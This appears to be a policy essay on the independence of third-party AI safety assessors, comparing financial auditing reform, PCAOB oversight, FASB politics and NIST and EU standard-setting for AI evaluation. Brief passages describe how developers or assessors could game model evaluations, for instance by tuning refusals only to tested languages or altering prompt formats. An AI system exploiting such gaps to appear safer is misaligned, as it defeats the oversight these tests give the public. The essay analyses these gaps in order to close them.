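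A small pool of assessors makes random assignment harder. Any competent audit firm could measure smoke, but an expert on deceptive models may know little about biology. If two of five assessors lacked the right expertise and two others sold products built on the developer's model, only one would be left to draw. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors must first learn a client's affairs, as in financial auditing. AI assessors probably need longer assignments for the same reason. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute could take the role of the engineering colleges, since they don't compete for developers' fees.

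Central payment would be easy to copy once someone had decided the fee. The researchers in Gujarat based theirs on the board's own charges for taking samples. Nobody has a comparable price list for testing frontier models, and if the fee were too low, assessors would have the same reason to cut corners that Gujarat's auditors had.

An assigned assessor also needs a legal right to see the evidence, because a developer may be less helpful to an assessor it did not choose. India's 2025 rules let government-assigned auditors enter a site, take samples and demand documents. In Gujarat, the board could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, yet about three in ten factories in the experiment did not submit one in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty factories were avoiding the audits.

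Accurate reports would also need to have consequences. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the factories at least once, so owners knew a bad report could shut their factories down. Under the White House Accord, a developer that receives a bad report from its auditor faces no penalty from anyone outside the company.

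## Audit and accounting standards after Enron

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress restricted the relationship between listed companies and their financial auditors and created a new body to inspect the auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories once did.

Enron, an energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen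 specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off the account.

Enron's $52 million in fees was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below the 10 or 15% that usually counts as a threat to independence. But the fees mattered a great deal to the Houston office and the partner in charge, so a cap on one client's share of the whole firm's income would not have addressed the problem. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies in 2002 after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court later overturned. That penalty fell on all of its roughly 85,000 employees, few of whom had ever worked on Enron. In the first section's formula, the Houston partners had most of *F* to lose, while the whole firm bore *L*.

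### What Sarbanes–Oxley requires

Congress responded in July 2002 with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002). Its main rules on independence address different pressures.

| Rule | What it requires | Pressure it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on other services | An auditor may not sell an audit client eight listed kinds of service, including bookkeeping, financial software design, internal auditing and legal work | Fear of losing other business; checking one's own work |
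| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave a client after five years | Personal ties, and a partner's stake in keeping one client |
| Cooling-off period | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on its audit at that firm within the past year | Hope of a senior job with the client; deference to a former colleague |
| Audit committee | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Managers' power to replace a strict auditor |
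| Inspections | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) re-checks a sample of each firm's audits | A low chance that anyone will catch leniency |
| Levy | Listed companies must pay for the PCAOB and for the body that writes accounting standards | Companies' power to withhold money from either body |

The ban on other services still lets an auditor give tax advice if the audit committee approves it in advance. Steven Bainbridge, a law professor, argued in Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) that this exception makes it too easy for firms to lose their independence. The ban also does not apply to the audit fee itself. However, audit firms must tell the PCAOB how much each listed client pays them for audits and for other work. California's law does not clearly require the same of an IVO.

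Lead partners already had to rotate before the Act, but they could stay for seven years, according to EY (2017), which is itself subject to the rule. The SEC then required partners to wait five years before returning to the same client, as FindLaw explains. Bainbridge objects that rotation ends the partner's personal relationship with the client but not the firm's. The new partner takes over an account that the firm still wants to keep.

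Making companies change audit firms would address that, and the Act ordered a study of the idea. In 2011 the PCAOB asked for public comment on it, and most of the hundreds of people and organisations that replied were against it. One objection is that a new partner needs two or three years to learn a client's business, and a new firm perhaps a year more. Another is that only four large audit firms are left, and a company has even fewer to choose from if one of them already sells it services that an auditor may not sell to a company it audits. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid compulsory firm rotation. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB still dropped the idea. The European Union requires rotation, generally after ten years.

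The cooling-off rule covers only a few senior posts, so a junior auditor can finish an audit and join the client's finance department the next month. Even so, the rule deters the client as well as the auditor, because a company that hires its former auditor as finance chief too soon must find a new audit firm.

Sarbanes–Oxley gives the audit committee the power to hire the auditor, a power the White House Accord does not give its board committees. But the directors on an audit committee still work for the company, and they may not want bad news published.

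### An inspector that audit firms do not pay

Before 2002, accounting firms mostly reviewed each other's work. Now a firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to audit any listed company. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine firms or cancel their registration.

The Act is meant to separate the PCAOB from the profession it inspects. Exactly two of its five members must be current or former certified accountants. If the chair is one of the two, he or she must have been out of practice for at least five years before appointment. Members work full time and may not take money from accounting firms, except fixed pensions. Fines pay for accounting students' scholarships, so the PCAOB does not gain by imposing them. This avoids the problem Bova and colleagues found with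 bounties, which reward an inspector only when somebody misbehaves.

Inspection reports are partly secret. The PCAOB publishes what it found wrong with individual audits, but it may publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to fix faults, but an audit committee choosing between two firms can't see which had serious quality-control problems last year.

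Most of the PCAOB's money comes from the levy, whose current terms are in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Stockbrokers pay a small part, and each listed company's share is

company's charge = amount due from all listed companies × (company's market value ÷ total market value)

Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reports that in an early year the PCAOB billed more than 8,500 companies. Nearly two-thirds owed $1,000 or less, and the largest 1,000 owed 87% of the total. No company can threaten the PCAOB by refusing to pay, and few pay enough to make lobbying about the bill worthwhile. If a levy on a dozen AI developers used the same formula, two or three of them might pay most of it. They couldn't withhold the money, but they would have a strong reason to lobby for a smaller budget.

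### Stock options and the retreat of a standard-setter

The levy also funds the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body that writes accounting rules for US companies. In the 1990s, when FASB still relied on donations and sales of its publications, it tried to make companies count stock options as a cost.

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a price set now. Suppose a company grants its executives options on a million shares, and each option is worth $10. The executives have received $10 million of pay, but under the old rules the company usually recorded no cost if the option price equaled the share price on the day of the grant. In June 1993 FASB published a draft rule that would have required companies to estimate the options' value and deduct it from profits.

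FASB received more than 1,700 letters, about 1,000 of them form letters, and held six days of public hearings. Most of the letters opposed the draft. Some raised real technical problems with the usual formulas for pricing options, which assumed that the holder could sell them. Employees can't sell theirs, and many exercise them early. Other critics warned that lower reported profits would make it harder for young technology companies to raise money. That may have been true, but it had no bearing on whether the options were a cost. The large accounting firms, several of which had favoured reporting that cost in the 1980s, now sided with their clients.

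Opponents also went to Congress. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution against the change. In October Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to approve every new FASB standard, which would have ended much of FASB's independence. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, urged FASB to give way and later called doing so his biggest mistake as chairman.

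FASB backed down in December 1994. Its final standard, published in 1995, let companies leave the cost of stock options out of their profit figures if they disclosed it in a note. FASB wrote in the standard that it had chosen disclosure to end a divisive debate, not because it thought this was the best solution. By early 2002, only two companies in the S&P 500, Boeing and Winn-Dixie, deducted the cost from their profits.

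The accounting scandals changed the politics. FASB published a new draft in March 2004 and received more than 14,000 letters, many of them again hostile. In July the House voted 312 to 111 to limit the requirement to options held by a company's five top executives. The Senate never voted on the bill, and in December FASB required companies to record the full cost of options.

### Could a levy have saved the first draft?

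If a levy had funded FASB in 1994, companies and accounting firms could not have punished it by stopping their donations. But a levy could not have stopped Lieberman's bill or made Levitt support the draft, and the bill and Levitt's lack of support were probably the decisive pressures. Even with a secure income, a body that gets its authority from government has to worry about losing that authority.

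The levy that funded FASB by 2004 may have helped it resist pressure over stock options that year, but one case cannot show how much, because too much else had changed. Enron and other scandals had discredited companies' accounts, many companies had started to deduct the cost of options voluntarily, and international standard-setters had already made the deduction compulsory.

Public comment worked better as a source of technical criticism than as a measure of opinion. Companies that expected to report lower profits had an obvious reason to write, while each of the millions of shareholders who might benefit from clearer accounts had little reason to. Publishing the letters did not protect FASB once the same companies had persuaded the Senate. A body consulting on AI tests could face the same problem if a developer lost the technical argument and then took its complaint to Congress.

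### The inspectors who wanted jobs at KPMG

The levy also does nothing about pressure on individual staff. In 2014 PCAOB inspectors found serious faults in about half of the audits they examined at KPMG, one of the four remaining large firms. KPMG then recruited people who knew how the inspectors worked. Brian Sweet left the PCAOB for KPMG in 2015, taking confidential documents that showed which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, passed Sweet more information while she was seeking a job at KPMG, which later hired her.

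Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, then supplied lists of planned inspections in 2016 and 2017. Wada had missed a promotion and was hoping for a job at KPMG. Senior KPMG partners used the 2016 list to have staff review the selected audits again and improve the paperwork before inspectors saw it. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner was told that an audit was due for inspection and reported the leak.

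KPMG dismissed those involved, and in 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams. The SEC did not stop the firm from auditing listed companies. There were only four large audit firms, so removing one would have left thousands of companies looking for a new auditor, some with hardly any choice. Regulators of AI assessors could face the same problem.

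Sarbanes–Oxley's rule for former PCAOB staff would not have prevented the leak. It bars them for up to a year from representing a firm in its dealings with the PCAOB, but it doesn't stop them from taking a job at a firm they have just inspected. The hope of such a job tempted Holder and Wada. A ban on joining a recently inspected firm would have been more useful, though it would have made it harder to recruit experienced auditors as inspectors. A list of planned tests would be at least as valuable to an AI developer as the leaked information was to the audit firm.

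### Did inspections make audits better?

Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of it. Some of the best evidence comes from *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020). PCAOB oversight began at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so the study could compare companies already under oversight with similar ones that weren't yet. This helps to separate the effect of oversight from the effects of Sarbanes–Oxley's other reforms. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses once oversight had started, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The evidence is indirect, since investors could have been wrong to do so.

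Foreign companies listed in the US need a registered auditor, but some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls than auditors it could not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways from those that refused, so this evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment like Gujarat's.

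Two other studies measured how the market responded. Aobdia and Shroff (2017) found that foreign auditors gained 4 to 6% in market share after the PCAOB published inspection reports on them, so at least some clients preferred an auditor that an outsider had checked. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the US market after Sarbanes–Oxley. On average, these auditors were of lower quality than those that stayed, and their clients' new auditors were more likely to warn of possible failure. But besides the prospect of inspections, the cost of registration and other new rules could have driven small firms out.

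Inspectors still find many faults. They judged that the four largest firms had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 26% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These figures don't measure how many company accounts are wrong, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, and an auditor can do too little work on accounts that turn out to be correct. The fall is only weak evidence of improvement, because the mix of audits inspected changes every year.

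The studies suggest that re-checks improve audits even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor. The evidence from New York's emissions stations is less encouraging, because stations there kept competing to give lenient results despite re-checks. One difference is that PCAOB inspectors examine both the auditor's final verdict and its working papers, which firms must keep for seven years. AI assessors would need to keep similar records.

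### Abolition by a vote, or by the budget

Congress meant the PCAOB to have some distance from politics. It is legally a private nonprofit, its members serve five-year terms, and its income does not depend on yearly votes in Congress. But the SEC appoints the members and must approve every rule and budget. The Act let the SEC remove members only for good cause until the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The SEC has since replaced most or all of the board several times after a change of president.

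In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the PCAOB. A provision in President Trump's main tax and spending bill would have given its work to the SEC within a year and barred the SEC from collecting the levy. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The SEC had set aside up to $100 million for the work, a quarter of the PCAOB's budget, according to Flook's *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* (2025).

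The Senate was using a procedure that lets a simple majority pass budget measures. On 19 June its parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, decided that the provision was not mainly about the budget and would need 60 votes, and it came out of the bill. *Dismantling the PCAOB Through Reconciliation Violates the Byrd Rule* (CFA Institute, 2025), a letter from former PCAOB members and academics, had made the same argument two weeks earlier. The PCAOB therefore survived because of a rule of Senate procedure, not because of its levy, and a bill with 60 votes in the Senate could still abolish it.

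The SEC then used its own powers. Its new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to leave, and she did so in July 2025. In October the remaining members proposed cutting their own pay by 20%, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). Atkins had already said the SEC would look at their pay when it reviewed the budget, and in December they voted for much larger cuts (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*).

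| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million |
| Levy | $375.9 million | $306 million |
| Chair's pay | $672,676 | about $323,000 |
| Other members' pay | $546,891 | about $317,000 |
| Staff at year end | 864 | 817 |

Atkins argues that somebody has to control a body that can charge companies whatever it needs. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026), he says the levy "functions as a tax" and describes the SEC's oversight as a check on the PCAOB's power over audit firms. The PCAOB also had some room to save. Christina Ho, a departing board member, pointed out that its budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025 and that it usually spent over 7% less than it was allowed. The 2026 budget was only about 4% below what the PCAOB expected to spend in 2025.

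The KPMG leak makes it harder to decide how much PCAOB staff should be paid. Sarbanes–Oxley allows the PCAOB to match private salaries so that it can hire experts who would otherwise work for audit firms. Most staff kept their pay in 2026, but the best-paid took cuts, and they are probably the people audit firms would most like to hire.

In early 2026 the SEC appointed three new members and a new chair, retired EY auditor Demetrios Logothetis, to the PCAOB, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The PCAOB has since become less demanding of the largest audit firms. In June it proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that they have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB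 reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

At the same time, the PCAOB has consulted the public more. Hagy (2026) reports in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* that the board took comments on its agenda for new standards for the first time and then revised the agenda. But unlike audit firms, most investors don't employ specialists who can answer such requests. Closing the investors' office while inviting more comments could therefore give the firms more influence, even though anyone can comment.

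None of this proves that audit firms have captured the PCAOB. Voters elected a government that wanted lighter regulation, and the PCAOB's policy changed accordingly. Hadfield and Clark would count some of that as democratic control. But such control can also make a supposedly independent body serve the government's other aims. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, says one PCAOB proposal would help the SEC replace companies' quarterly reports with half-yearly ones, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Investor group says audit board plan would help SEC end quarterly reports* (2026).

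In November 2026 the PCAOB approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, about 12% below its 2025 level. The SEC still has to approve it, according to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. FASB's budget is better protected because it does not need SEC approval, although the SEC does review FASB's levy. A levy for AI assessors could follow either model. Under the PCAOB model, developers could not withhold their own payments but could still ask the government to cut everyone's.

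## Public comment on NIST's draft methods for AI evaluation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency, publishes drafts on how to test AI and invites comments on them, much as FASB does for accounting, but companies don't have to follow the final guidance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models and writes guidance for others who test them.

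A court can strike down a binding rule if the agency ignored significant comments, but NIST has no duty to answer comments on voluntary guidance. But legislators can later turn guidance into law. SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 members, gave Colorado's new AI law as an example in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). Under SB 813, California must now identify existing standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs) to use, and NIST's are obvious candidates. The wording of a voluntary draft could therefore determine what an assessor checks.

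### The center's agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the center test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, and the center has renegotiated the two older ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The center can test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so the center's testers can avoid the refusals that limited outside tests of Claude Fable 5.

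Taxpayer funding is the center's main protection, since it has no client's fees to lose. But it still needs the companies' permission, and it would lose much of its purpose if the largest developers stopped sending it models. In the formula for evaluators that depend on access, *F* is therefore zero but *A* is not. The public announcements describe what the center may test, but include little about who decides whether to publish a bad result or how a company can withdraw. The government has also made the center the industry's main point of contact, according to OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which gives its staff another reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

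### What changed in AI 800-1

NIST AI 800-1 is guidance for developers on preventing people from misusing models to build weapons, attack computer systems or make abusive images. The first version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), was open for comment from 26 July to 9 September 2024. More than 70 experts replied, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

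Many commenters also published their submissions themselves. They fall into roughly four groups:

- Business groups such as SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) mostly wanted lighter duties for developers and less public disclosure.
- Supporters of open models, which anyone can download and modify, included Mozilla (2024) and the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits. They objected to advice that assumed a developer could always monitor or withdraw its model.
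- Researchers, including groups at Stanford and the nonprofit GovAI, mostly wanted more precise methods.
- Think tanks and advocacy groups ranged from EPIC (2024), which campaigns for privacy, to the free-market group behind TechFreedom's *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*.

One change to the draft matches a public comment almost word for word. The 2024 draft recommended that developers describe each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it". Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) called this too vague and asked NIST to list the key elements: data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (the settings used to run the model) and evaluator models (which grade the answers). The U.S. AI Safety Institute's revised draft (2025) lists the same five elements in the same order.

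That small addition could make leniency easier to catch. The Stanford researchers cited a study in which changing only the format of the prompts moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An assessor that wanted to please a client could make a model look less dangerous without changing any questions, and a second assessor would struggle to prove it without a record of the prompts. The researchers also asked that developers publish how far a model's training data overlaps with the test questions, but the 2025 draft specifically asks developers only to measure it.

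A second change closely matches the Chamber of Commerce's request that NIST make clear that companies need not publish their documentation. The 2024 draft described documentation as information to share with the public or selected parties. The 2025 draft adds "internal record-keeping" as a purpose and suggests that a company might show sensitive details only to national security authorities. But NIST kept its separate advice to publish regular transparency reports, even though SIIA had warned that disclosure could give criminals a roadmap.

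Other requests had mixed results. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a submission from Schuett, Williams and other GovAI researchers, argued that risk estimates are too uncertain to be the only basis for a release decision. It asked NIST to let developers also set thresholds for a model's capabilities. NIST tied its advice more closely to capabilities but dropped the recommendation to set a threshold for each threat.

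| Subject | 2024 draft | 2025 draft | Who had asked for something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an evaluation | Give enough detail to reproduce it | Adds five examples of what to describe | Stanford HAI |
| Documentation | Share with the public or selected parties | May also be for internal records | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Which risk counts | One practice compares the model with tools criminals already have | The whole document covers only the extra, or "marginal", risk that a model adds | AI Alliance, SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechFreedom |
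| Thresholds | Define an unacceptable level of risk for each threat | Match expected capabilities to safeguards | Schuett and colleagues, in part |
| Release | Widen access only when risks are adequately managed | Base the decision on the available safeguards and how well they work | SIIA, which called the old version extremely difficult to meet |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts independent of the developer | Consider independence among other factors | Unknown |

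A match between a comment and a later change doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. NIST's staff may have had the same idea, and several groups often wanted the same thing. The AI Alliance later announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group worried about catastrophic risk, also welcomed several changes that matched its earlier advice.

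The last row of the table matters most for independence. In 2024 NIST advised developers to rely on "meaningfully independent" outside experts whose incentives did not conflict with finding faults. The Federation of American Scientists praised this advice. In 2025 NIST advised developers to choose a red team for its ability to succeed, and listed independence and a lack of conflicting incentives among the factors to consider. A developer that used only its own staff could plausibly claim to have followed the new version. The change may be justified, since insiders know the model and experts are scarce. But NIST did not mention the change in its summary of revisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer asked for it.

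NIST released the revised draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office and revoked the executive order that called for the guidance. A second round of comments closed on 15 March. EBRC, a group of engineering biologists, asked NIST in its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025) to do more about specialised tools for designing chemicals and organisms. Schuett and colleagues had raised biological design tools in the previous round, and NIST had left such specialised models outside the guidance.

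NIST does not appear to have published a final version. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a post on an AI audit firm's blog that was updated in March 2026, calls the document an active initiative "as of August 14, 2025". This is weak evidence that anyone is still working on it.

### Comments that NIST does not plan to publish

The center released another draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It gives advice on choosing automated benchmarks (sets of test questions that a computer can run and score), running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by email and said the center "does not plan to publish this feedback". Anyone who wants to read the comments might have to file a freedom-of-information request.

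According to the same page, the draft reflects the center's experience of evaluating models with leading US AI organisations. That experience probably improved the guidance. But developers could influence the methods through this work before the public saw a draft, and could then ask for changes without the public seeing their requests.

A few commenters published their own submissions. EPIC (2026) joined 17 other groups in a letter led by the National Fair Housing Alliance. The groups wanted NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement and to encourage benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered research on how reliable AI agents are. If NIST ignores either submission in the final version, the commenters who sent it will not know whether someone else argued against it.

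NIST was more open in a consultation on the security of AI agents that it ran at almost the same time. NIST (2026) promised to post every relevant comment "without change or redaction". In *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute could therefore count more than 80 substantive comments and report their main message, that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one.

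| Consultation | Comment period | Comments | Can the public read them? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, 2024 draft | 26 July to 9 September 2024 | From more than 70 experts | Online docket, and many commenters' own websites | Revised draft |
| AI 800-1, 2025 draft | 15 January to 15 March 2025 | No published total | Online docket for comments filed there | No final version found |
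| Security of AI agents | 8 January to 9 March 2026 | More than 80 substantive | Yes, unredacted | A request for information, not a draft |
| AI 800-2, benchmarks | 30 January to 31 March 2026 | No published total | NIST does not plan to publish them | No final version found |
| AI 200-2, a general framework for evaluating AI | Opened in August 2026 | No published total | NIST "may release" them | Draft |

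### Whose comments change the rules?

Research on binding rules gives some reason to worry when nobody can compare comments with results. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Coders recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation than the draft contained, and whether the final rule had moved in that direction. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose.

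These were mostly obscure rules, with perhaps 50 comments each, so they are a fairly good comparison for NIST's drafts. But the study can't show whether the changes were bad. Businesses may persuade officials because they know what a rule would cost or, like the insurers that wrote to S&P, have data that nobody else has. Yackee and Yackee also acknowledge that earlier studies had not found the same bias.

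Interest groups may have less influence when Congress is paying attention. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, found this pattern across 40 rules and 1,444 comments, but found no such effect for attention from the president. FASB's retreat on stock options, which followed pressure from Congress, is an important exception.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies respond more to comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. The 18 groups that wrote jointly about AI 800-2 may have had more effect than they would have had separately. Most of them were civil society groups, though, and including an AI company or a testing firm might have made the coalition more persuasive.

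Companies can also lobby outside the comment process. The White House reviews important draft regulations before agencies publish them, and interest groups can meet the reviewers. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. It found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65% of participants in these meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. The center favours stronger regulation, but its figures are consistent with Haeder and Yackee's findings.

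NIST's voluntary guidance may never go through this White House review, but the FRONTIER Act's rules on IVOs probably would. A developer that failed to weaken a conflict-of-interest rule through public comment could then try again during the review.

### Millions of fake comments

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal submitted more than 7.7 million under invented names.

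A million copies of one letter take time to sort, but they should do little other harm to an agency that weighs arguments instead of counting votes. Language models make the sorting harder because they can write every letter differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme. These were more than half of the comments submitted, and volunteers could not reliably tell them from comments written by people. Weiss then told officials which comments to ignore.

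When a NIST technical consultation draws only 70 or 80 genuine comments, a company could easily fake a consensus among experts by submitting a hundred well-written letters from invented engineers. NIST (2026) says its staff may use AI to summarise the comments on AI 200-2. That will save time, but the summary could report the fake consensus as real unless somebody checks who the commenters are.

Requiring real names would help, but it would silence some useful critics, such as a developer's employee who knows that a test doesn't work. NIST could privately confirm who commenters are and let them stay anonymous to the public.

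### Conditions for useful comment

A public docket is the easiest improvement, since NIST has already used one for other consultations. It lets researchers trace requests, as they can for AI 800-1, and lets commenters correct each other. NIST would also have to publish written replies to explain the weaker advice on independent red teams. S&P, a private company, answered critics of its insurance method more fully than NIST answered the commenters on AI 800-1, and NIST could group similar comments in its replies as S&P did.

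Commenters should also disclose who funds them. A trade association's interest is obvious from its name, but some think tanks take money from technology companies. A reader who does not know this may mistake a developer's argument for independent support. The same rule should apply to safety groups whose donors hold shares in AI companies.

Short comment periods are hardest on groups that have other work to do. The 2024 draft of AI 800-1 was open for comment for 45 days, but the official notice did not appear until 8 August, so anyone who relied on it had 32 days. Later consultations allowed about 60. Even with more time, a small charity may need to find an expert willing to work for free. California's utility regulator addresses this by ordering utilities to pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. A levy on AI developers could fund a similar scheme, provided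 the developers had no say in who received the money.

Taking public comments and replying to them need not take very long. By early December 2026, AI 800-1 had been a draft for 862 days, and its two comment periods took up 104 of them, or 12%. Drafting, politics and perhaps a shortage of staff accounted for the rest. Written replies would add some weeks. Developers and assessors can also use a voluntary draft while NIST revises it, which they could not safely do with a binding rule that might change.

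Secrecy is a harder problem. AI 800-1 advises developers to publish as much about their tests as they can without endangering the public, but that can still leave the questions unchecked. For an ordinary benchmark, a standard-setter could publish a random sample of the questions and then remove them from the test. If 5% of the questions in a 1,000-question benchmark were faulty, a sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of them, and careful readers could then warn that the rest need checking. A developer that trained its model on the sample would gain nothing directly, because those questions would no longer count. Even if they did count, a model able to answer 40% of the other questions would score only 43% overall.

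Publishing a sample of test questions would not work for questions about making a biological weapon, because even a sample could help an attacker. A few reviewers with security clearance would have to check those questions, and the standard-setter could publish how many faults the reviewers found and who employs them.

Publishing a method can also help a developer pass the tests without making its model safe. If the method tests only requests in English, a developer could train its model to refuse dangerous requests in English and neglect other languages. Keeping the method secret would hide that gap from the developer, but also from critics who could tell NIST to close it. A better approach is to publish the general method, invite people to point out what it misses, and let assessors add unannounced tests.

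## European AI standards and the public enquiry

NIST's guidance on testing AI is voluntary, but in the European Union a technical standard written by a private body can gain legal effect. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It requires, for example, that any remaining risk be "acceptable". The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, write the detailed standards. A separate code of practice, written by different people, covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

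### How a private standard gains legal effect

In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. When they finish a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard and gives companies that follow it a "presumption of conformity", meaning the law presumes that they comply with the parts of the AI Act the standard covers.

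A company may comply without following a harmonised standard, but it then has to show that its own method is good enough. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, notes in the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way to prove compliance.

Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess themselves instead of hiring an outside assessor, so the company that has to meet a vague standard will often decide what it means. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, warned that a company could complete every required step for finding and correcting bias in its data and still sell a system that discriminates.

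### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. An expert usually joins through a national standards body, which charges a membership fee. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and send experts through each.

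Experts in the working groups that draft the standards represent only themselves and their employers, and they try to reach a consensus. Countries cast the votes, and larger countries' votes count for more. Each national body gathers its members in a "mirror committee", which agrees on a position that the country's delegation must then defend.

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write their standards, so the experts' employers usually cover their time and travel. Developers therefore pay many of the people who write the standards for their products, much as they pay the assessors who judge those products. A charity that wants to send an expert has to raise the money.

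Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who were involved in JTC 21.

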